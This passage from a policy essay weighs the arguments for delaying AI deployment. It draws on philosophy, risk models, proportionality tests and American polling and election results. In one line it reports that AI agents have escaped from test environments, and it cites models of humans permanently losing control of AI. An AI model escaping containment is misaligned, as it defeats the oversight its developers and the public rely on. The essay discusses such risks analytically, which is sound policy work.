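Part of the difference may be that the EU bans are harder to change. In New Orleans, four council members were enough to change the rule. To repeal one of the EU bans, the Commission would have to propose the repeal, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states would have to agree. The high-risk delay met all these requirements, though, so the requirements protect a rule only while some of the institutions still support it.

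The surviving bans also target practices that few respectable firms want to defend. No large industry was fighting for social scoring, for example, so these bans are poor evidence that a law can resist strong demand. The ban on AI-generated intimate images is stronger evidence, because many people had made them, but the victims of such images are easy to identify and the ban had applied for only a few days by early December 2026. Bans on facial recognition gave way when they faced an organized group of users with a sympathetic purpose.

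The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have faced the hardest test, because companies with money and political support asked the EU to suspend them and it refused. But so far they have mainly required developers to produce documents, assess risks and answer questions. The Commission has not yet ordered a developer to withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use.

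## What could justify stopping deployment that people want

A government that keeps people from using an AI system they want owes them a justification, even if its law can survive years of lobbying. Supporters of restriction usually offer one of four reasons. Each combines a principle about what governments may do with a claim about the system.

| Argument | Principle | Claim about the AI system | Conclusion |
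|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | A government may restrict people's choices to prevent serious harm to others | Deployment would harm others or put them at serious risk | The government may stop it |
| Prior consent | People may bind their own later choices | The users freely agreed in advance to go without it | Others may hold them to the agreement |
| Paternalism | A government may override choices that would badly harm the people who make them | Using the system would badly harm its users | The government may withhold it from them |
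| Precaution | A government may act against a possible catastrophe before anyone has proved the danger | Deployment could plausibly cause a catastrophe | The government may delay it |

### Harm to other people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a society may use force against its members only to prevent harm to others. His principle also covers a definite risk of harm, so a legislature could act before a disaster. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a clear case, because the victims would have had no say in its release.

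Critics object that almost everything people do harms someone. A good translation model takes work from translators, and if that counted as harm, a government could ban nearly any useful product. Mill replied that losing out in fair competition is not the kind of harm that justifies force. He added that even real harm to others does not always justify interference. Cars kill strangers every day, but governments let people drive because the benefits are large and other rules reduce the danger. Harm to others gives a government grounds to consider restricting an AI system, but the government still has to weigh that harm against what people would lose from the restriction.

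### Consent given in advance

If a person agrees in advance to a limit on their use of AI, enforcing it respects their choice even if they later want it lifted. Ulysses' crew similarly respected his choice when they refused his pleas to be untied, because he had told them beforehand not to untie him.

People may change their minds for good reasons, which makes binding rules harder to justify. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller would give up the freedom that entitled him to choose. A permanent limit on a person's use of AI would raise a milder version of the same problem.

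Defenders can reply that the limit can be temporary. In Britain, gamblers can bar themselves from every licensed gambling website for six months, one year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. An AI company could offer a similar option to adults who worry about their chatbot use. But consent justifies a limit only for those who gave it. A national ban also binds people who voted against it, and whether anyone can consent for a whole society is a separate dispute.

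### Protecting people from their own choices

Mill allowed one kind of interference for a person's own good. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he should be free to cross. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides a choice even when the person understands it and makes it freely.

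The usual objection to hard paternalism is that officials know far less about a person's life than the person does, may be biased, and do not have to live with the result. Sarah Conly replies in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals, so a ban can help them get what they want. This is plausible for seat belts, since hardly anyone wants to be injured in a crash, but less plausible for a flattering chatbot, because some adults may want comfort and accept that it comes with flattery.

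Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003) proposed a compromise called asymmetric paternalism. They favour rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and burden everyone else very little. An example would be a one-day wait before a user can buy a year's subscription to a companion app.

### Precaution

The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not postpone cost-effective action because they lack full scientific certainty.

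The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because inaction has risks too. Withholding an AI system might leave a disease without a cure, and the resulting deaths would also be irreversible. Supporters can answer by limiting the principle to catastrophes a society could not recover from. Some people will die while a useful AI system is delayed, but the society can still deploy it later, whereas it could not recover from extinction. This is a good reply, but it covers only a few of the dangers people attribute to AI.

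### When only the user is at risk

If an AI system endangers only the adult who chooses to use it, the argument from harm to others does not apply. Prior consent still justifies a limit for users who asked for one. Soft paternalism justifies warning users and perhaps making them wait briefly, but not stopping them once they understand the danger. Hard paternalism could justify a ban, but only to people who accept its principle.

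Precaution also becomes a much weaker reason to stop deployment. If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, users should be told that, but an informed adult may accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in early drug trials do.

Few AI systems affect only the people who use them. Even a chatbot's advice about a quarrel affects the other person in it, and the main dangers of frontier models fall on people who may never use them.

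### The value of waiting to learn

Delay may have option value, so it can be worthwhile even when a system is probably safe. Suppose releasing a model now brings a benefit of 5 in the first year, followed by either a further 50 with probability 0.9 or an irreversible loss of 100 with probability 0.1. If the developer waits a year, everyone forgoes the 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
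|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn which case holds, and release only if it is safe | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 | 45 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and release anyway | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 | 35 |

If q is the probability of learning which case holds, waiting is worth 45q + 35(1 − q), or 35 + 10q. This is more than 40 only if q is above one-half. A pause therefore needs to be used for research that is likely enough to succeed. If the possible loss were 300 instead of 100, q would only have to be above one-sixth. If the probability of the loss were only 3%, waiting would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain to learn which case holds.

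The example assumes that nobody can undo the release. If the first year of use revealed the danger and the developer could then withdraw the model before the loss occurred, releasing now would be worth 5 + 45, or 50, which is more than releasing after any wait.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how productive safety research has to be during a pause. In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Models already in use remain dangerous during a pause, so a pause that produces no useful safety research only prolongs the exposure. In the main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its safety limit and deadline, doing that research first and then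 resuming development reduces the chance to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements about AI risk, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. They are more useful for showing what the case for a pause depends on than for setting its length.

### How quickly to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

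*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might be able to cause a disaster through misuse. If a disaster happens, it does more damage the more productive the technology has become, and some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe.

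Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and then accelerating. Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Suppose using the technology for a year brings a benefit of Q and expected damage of 1.2Q. Society loses 0.2Q on average, and doubling the technology's productivity doubles the loss. Once society has learned enough to lower the expected damage to 0.8Q, higher productivity increases the gain instead.

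In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't count all the damage to others. The paper concludes that applying the same regulation to every industry helps but is generally not enough, because the danger varies by industry. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy might be a tax on machine learning plus restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

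The model supports slow adoption partly because, in its basic version, society learns as time passes, no matter how widely firms use the technology. If most learning came from use, slow adoption would also slow learning.

### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. He chose the 1% purely for illustration.

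The answer depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones represents it with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

Society should stop deploying AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that threshold is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the current value is about 6. It rises as people become richer because they have more to lose.

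| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI-driven growth | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the stopping point is 5. The value of life is already above that, so society should not run the AI at all under any of the three curvatures.

On Jones's figures, when γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 to a maximum of 7, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the risk of extinction grows with the economy. If γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little of this risk, however much AI accelerates growth.

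If AI could greatly reduce mortality, the result changes, and a large risk of extinction might be acceptable. Extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, but Jones notes that lower death rates can be weighed directly against the risk of extinction, because both are measured in years of life.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably accept more risk than rich people. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, leaving the decision to them would expose other people to risks they would refuse.

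### Deaths during a delay

Longer lives are central to Bostrom's (2026) calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence made everyone as hard to kill as a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

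This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are the best waiting times in his basic model, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports them:

| Risk of disaster if launched now | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
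|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | Never launch | 15.9 years | 4.9 years | 2 years |

Suppose the risk of dying from the launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then cuts it by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%. But in the model, everyone also has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, and a person who dies while waiting loses an 80% chance of surviving the launch. That loss averages about 2 points per person, which roughly cancels the gain, so the best delay is short.

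The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for a short delay. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% rate gives people the right average number of years left but puts too many of their deaths in the near future. At 0.75%, the loss from waiting a year would be only about 0.6 points in this example, so the 2-point reduction in risk would clearly justify the wait.

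The best delay also depends on other assumptions. In the same example, discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, it falls to zero.

Whose interests are counted makes the largest difference. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity as a whole, so ordinary deaths do not count against waiting. If those other threats together posed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, this approach would imply a wait of about 29 years in the example where Bostrom recommends eight months. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

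In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, it is better still to let the length of the pause depend on their results.

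In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter rejected the comparison with surgery because a patient chooses whether to have an operation, while the paper's planner decides for everyone by adding up years of life. Others pointed out that AI could lead to outcomes worse than death, or that medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people was one part of a more complex moral view, and agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile.

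### The case against restriction

Some people die because a treatment arrives late, even if nobody can name them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked had more than halved the number reaching the market and left patients worse off overall. AI could speed up research in every branch of medicine, so a similar slowdown could do far more harm. The harm would also be unequal. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than those who are healthy and comfortable.

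Regulators may also be bad at deciding what to hold back. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he accepts the objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He also concedes that a law written before the dangers are clear can impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks.

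Anthropic's worry that the least careful developers would set the pace during a pause applies to countries too. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). If a less careful developer built the dangerous system anyway, the public would have given up the benefits of the delayed models without becoming safer.

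Some faults show up only when people use a product, as with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Using weaker AI systems also gives schools, courts and companies time to adapt before stronger ones arrive. Bostrom adds that better chips and continued research could make AI advance suddenly after a pause.

Adam Thierer argues more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, competition, education and changes in social norms, and that basing policy on worst cases prevents the best outcomes. Nobody planned most uses of the internet, so a regulator asked to approve them in advance could not have known what benefits would be lost by refusing.

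A temporary restriction may also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that present bias could prolong a delay. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge would give more weight to the immediate danger than to the distant benefits, and would postpone again. A society that binds itself to wait might therefore also need a rule that forces it to end the delay.

### Replies to the critics

The medical argument is strongest against broad bans. A restriction on using the newest model to build its successor would still let hospitals and drug companies use that model. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, so faster approval might save more lives than an AI model that arrives two months sooner. But if the pace of AI research limits medical progress, a two-month delay could postpone every later cure by two months.

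American drug regulation also offers an example of a delay that worked. In 1960 a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the sedative thalidomide, kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Kelsey's caution spared many American families from those birth defects, but much of the evidence of harm came from countries where patients were already taking the drug.

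The worry about careless rivals is weaker for short pauses, since Chinese models trail American ones by several months. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped improving their models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader pausing alone would be overtaken after about 12 months, although this largely reflects the catch-up time assumed in its model. A national law would also bind careless developers at home.

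Learning from use makes sense when people can correct their mistakes. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but nobody could recall a model that a thief had copied or a virus that a model had helped design. Releasing a model to a small group first can provide some of the same experience with less danger.

Thierer accepts restrictions where the harm would be highly likely, immediate and catastrophic or irreversible, so much of his disagreement with supporters of AI restriction is about how likely the harm is and who has to prove it. Demanding strong proof is reasonable before restricting a writing assistant that might give bad advice, but much less reasonable when people could prove the danger only by suffering the catastrophe.

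### A test of proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test to decide whether a law restricts people's rights too much. An adapted version can combine the arguments for and against restricting AI. Under this version, there must be evidence for the risk beyond a story about what might happen. The rule must be likely to reduce the risk, and there must be no milder rule that would reduce it nearly as well. What people lose must also be in proportion to the harm the rule prevents.

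A rule could ban companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, for adults. These products pose a real risk to some users. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that several companion apps often responded to users who said goodbye by making them feel guilty or giving them a reason to stay. But De Freitas has also led studies in which talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely. The evidence does not show that such products harm most adults who use them.

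A ban would probably not be very effective either, since users could ask a general chatbot to play the same part or run an open-weight model at home. It would also take something valuable from lonely people who have found little company elsewhere. A milder law could forbid the manipulative goodbyes and require companies to let users lock themselves out for a fixed period. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

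The ban therefore fails the test. It might pass if a chatbot seriously harmed a large share of its users and milder rules had not helped, or if the chatbot led users to hurt other people. Children are a different case, because the arguments for letting adults take their own risks depend on an adult's judgement.

The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to build its successors is easier to justify. The danger would fall largely on outsiders, so the justification does not depend on paternalism. The evidence for that danger is incomplete. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, and AI is speeding up research at frontier developers, but nobody has yet shown that a model can improve its successors without human help. The case for precaution is stronger here because people might not be able to regain control of AI once they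 had lost it.

To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to know which model a developer's researchers were using, as Gan points out in his comparison of similar rules. Embedded evaluators could check this, but they would also have to make sure developers did not relabel ordinary research as safety work, which the proposal exempts.

A milder rule might require safety tests but set no minimum wait. This would let safe models through sooner, but it would also reward a developer for finishing the tests quickly. A fixed waiting period removes that reward, since finishing early wouldn't let the developer deploy any sooner.

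Customers could still use the new model during the wait, so the wait would mainly slow progress on later ones. Even if it delayed all the benefits, the loss would be modest. In the option-value example, a delay of 73 days, a fifth of a year, would give up a benefit of 1, compared with 5 for a full year. The wait would then be worthwhile if researchers had more than a 10% chance of learning whether the model was safe, though they would also have less time to find out.

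The waiting period can pass the test only if someone uses the time to study the model and can act on a bad result. A regulator should also have to give new evidence for each extension, so that a short precaution does not become an unjustified permanent ban.

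## What the public says it wants, and what it uses

A legislature that imposes a waiting period will probably claim that the public wants one. Nobody can observe a long-run preference directly, so the claim needs indirect evidence. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in surveys, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices that have consequences. In the United States the two seem to conflict, because most people tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast while more and more of them use it.

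### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". According to Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026), 27% considered the pace about right, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

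Other pollsters get similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, even with a "not sure" option that 16% chose. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported similar views in 2023, when 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. That poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, but Pew has no such stake and its results are close.

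Few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes their view as wanting to slow development but not stop it. Most respondents also thought that the United States needed AI in order to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. The median share who were more concerned was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. By June 2026 the American figure was 52%, according to a survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for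 *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. This suggests support for rules, but not necessarily for delay, since people who feel more comfortable with AI might use it more.

### How the question shapes the answer

Some pollsters have made respondents choose between caution and speed.

One such survey is the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The poll sampled 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, again by the AI Policy Institute.

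| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Share choosing caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | Go slowly and get AI right the first time | Advance quickly despite errors | 77% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| AI Policy Institute | Keep tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries through a controlled approach | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party |

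The wording of the options favours caution. Hardly anyone wants errors, and the AI Policy Institute's cautious option included protection from terrorists. None of the cautious options mentioned a drawback that respondents would notice, such as a higher bill or a delay in getting a new medicine. The Fox question is the most useful of the three because it asked respondents to weigh caution against something many Americans want. Together with the CBS results, it suggests that people want to be both careful and ahead of China, but that most would choose care if they could not have both. They may not have thought about what falling behind would involve.

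### What people and firms use

OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom paid for a subscription. Most of the users live outside the United States, so the company's figures cover a different population from the American polls.

Surveys of Americans also show rapid growth in AI use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 21% of adults used AI every day for personal activities in November 2025, up from 14% in April. The share who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

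The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many firms seem to be buying AI because they expect it to pay off or fear falling behind, rather than because it has already raised their profits.

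Developers' revenue is growing quickly too, though the latest figures come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In August, Reuters put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion as of the end of July. These figures are recent sales projected over a whole year, not money already earned. Much of the revenue comes from businesses, and an employee who uses a chatbot because the company bought it reveals little about their own preferences.

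### Why users can sincerely want restraint

People can use a chatbot and want slower development without contradiction, because delaying the next model would leave the current one in place. Someone who writes letters with today's ChatGPT, for example, can also want OpenAI to take another six months over its successor. The two conflict only if a restriction would remove or weaken products people already use.

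Even people who wish the current models did not exist may have no reason to give them up, since OpenAI would still have more than 900 million other users. They can sincerely call for a slowdown while renewing their subscriptions, much like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok but stayed on it themselves.

People also judge AI in general more harshly than AI in their own lives. In an April 2026 Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. When asked about their own lives, 30% said it hurt and 26% said it helped. A person can find a chatbot useful and still fear what AI will do to the labour market. The gap may also mean that people get part of their picture of AI from the news, which could be more or less accurate than their own experience.

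Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an online survey of 5,154 adults, conducted in July 2026. Of these, 72% had used AI tools, and 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation. The sample was not random, so the exact shares are less reliable than Pew's, but clearly some people who use AI also worry about it.

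### The case for trusting use over words

An economist might argue that people's choices deserve more weight than their opinions. Paul Samuelson founded the theory of revealed preference in 1938 on the idea that we can learn what people want from what they choose among the options they can afford. A ChatGPT subscriber pays every month, whereas someone answering a poll spends a few minutes and can recommend a slowdown without losing anything.

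Research on privacy gives this argument some support. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered some MIT students free pizza for sharing their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more likely to give real addresses, even those who had said they cared about privacy. Support for slowing AI might disappear just as easily if restraint meant giving up a small benefit.

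The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, found in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* that voters who used AI tools the most also tended to be more optimistic. Overall, 42% thought AI would be more helpful in future and 39% thought it would be more harmful. If experience reassures people, many of today's worries could fade as use spreads.

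But optimists may be more willing to use AI, rather than becoming optimistic by using it, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations. Changes over time favour the first, because opinion did not improve as use grew. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' opinion of AI had worsened after two years of improving, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. If using AI did reassure people, the effect was too weak to show in these polls, though bad news about jobs or safety could have hidden it.

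Revealed preference is also limited by what people can buy. A subscription can show that a person prefers today's chatbot at its current price to none, but nobody can buy a slower AI industry, so purchases can't show whether people would pay for one. Votes come closer to measuring support for a slowdown, as do experiments in which choosing restraint means giving something up.

### Putting a price on restraint

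In a Politico poll, support for a new local data centre dropped when the question included a higher energy bill. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

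The poll attached a cost to building AI, not to restraining it, but support for restraint could fall just as sharply if it cost people money. As an illustration, if the share who want AI to slow down fell in the same proportions, 64% would become about 40% at $5 a month and 21% at $50. The drop could be smaller, because people who fear losing control of AI may care much more about it than most people care about a local data centre.

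Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only a human. The 14% were willing, at least in a survey, to accept a less accurate reading to keep AI out of the decision. The majority wanted a person to supervise the AI, which would make scans slower and perhaps more expensive, although the question did not mention a price.

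People can give more considered answers when they have time to learn about a trade-off and discuss it. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors weighed more accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions against less accurate ones that could. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. The jurors were thus willing to give up some performance for a safeguard, but only for some uses, which is a reason to doubt that the public has a single preference about AI deployment as a whole.

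In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a much larger exercise with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading balanced material, talking in small groups and questioning experts. By the end, most were willing to let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were dealing with AI. Meta sells such products, so it had an interest in the outcome. Like the English juries, participants considered how companies should design and use AI, but not whether they should delay its release.

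Researchers could test support for restraint more directly by adapting the method Bursztyn and colleagues used for TikTok. They could ask ChatGPT users how much money they would need to accept a six-month delay in their own access to the next model, then how much they would need, or would pay, for every company to delay its next model. A large difference between the answers would show that people value collective restraint even if they dislike waiting themselves. The researchers could tell a second group beforehand that the delay would also hold up medical research.

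### What voters decided in November

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 let voters act on their opinions, mostly about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, on ballots in 10 states. In early results, voters sided against the industry on all but one. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while others only advised officials to act.

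These votes are better evidence than a poll, because a town that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue and construction work. But they took place where opponents had already organized, and Ohio alone accounted for 21 of them. They also concerned where to put data centres, and a voter who worries about noise and electricity bills may be happy for one in another state to run the same chatbot. In the Politico poll, more people named higher electricity costs as their main concern about AI (29%) than job losses (21%).

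National results are harder to interpret. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. It also reports that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community, but that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres mattered to more than half of voters but were not the most crucial issue. The coverage also leaves it unclear whether NBC asked only about data centres, since The Free Press Journal says the question was about AI as well.

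Democrats who had campaigned partly for a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. One investment strategist told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the Texas race does not fit that description well. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, and his opponent accused him of doing so "in name only". Voters who wanted a pause could have believed either candidate, and many people probably voted on other issues.

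Campaign spending did not reliably win elections for either side of the debate over AI regulation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. The Israeli news site Ynet puts spending by supporters of regulation at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. Some of the pro-regulation money also came from the industry, as Anthropic had given about $40 million to organizations linked to one pro-regulation network. Alex Bores, a leading candidate of the safety movement, lost his Democratic primary in New York even though supporters of regulation had spent $19 million on the race and their opponents $8 million.

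### Support for slowing down, but not for a particular rule

A person who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast might want a 14-day wait before internal use, a 90-day one, or a permanent ban on superintelligence. Polls about specific limits narrow this down a little. Shortly before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is some evidence that voters support the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, but not that they support the bill's broader pause.

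Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation at all. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI. A legislature therefore can't assume that people who want AI to slow down also want that legislature to slow it.

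People may also be worried about different dangers. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. A waiting period on recursive self-improvement is meant to address loss of control, and might do little for a truck driver who expects a machine to take his job. AP-NORC's respondents rated both human control and protecting workers as highly important, but they didn't have to choose between them.

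Legislators can therefore fairly cite public opinion as a reason to favour slower development. But the polls don't show whether a delay should last 60 days or 90, and nobody yet knows how much support would remain if a delay raised prices or held back a treatment.

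## Whose long-run preference the rule serves

The public may not have a single long-run preference that a legislature can cite to justify a rule delaying AI deployment. People want different things at different times and disagree with one another, and some of those who will live under the rule do not exist yet. The people who write it also have interests of their own.

### Why the calmer self should prevail

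Ulysses gives his crew contradictory orders, one before the ship reaches the sirens and another within earshot of them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The answer seems easy because the sirens' victims die. If the song were harmless and stopping to listen only delayed the ship by an afternoon, the crew would have much less reason to side with the earlier Ulysses.

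The economist Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, sees no default reason to favour a person's disciplined side over their impulsive side. He calls the two sides the rule-oriented self and the impulsive self to avoid prejudging which should win. The rule-oriented self may need to defeat a drinking problem, but someone who always obeys it can become rigid and frustrated. Cowen's example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who timed his meals and evening walk to the minute and had his servant wake him at five every morning and ignore any pleas for more sleep. This discipline helped Kant produce great philosophy, but Cowen thinks it may have damaged his mental health.

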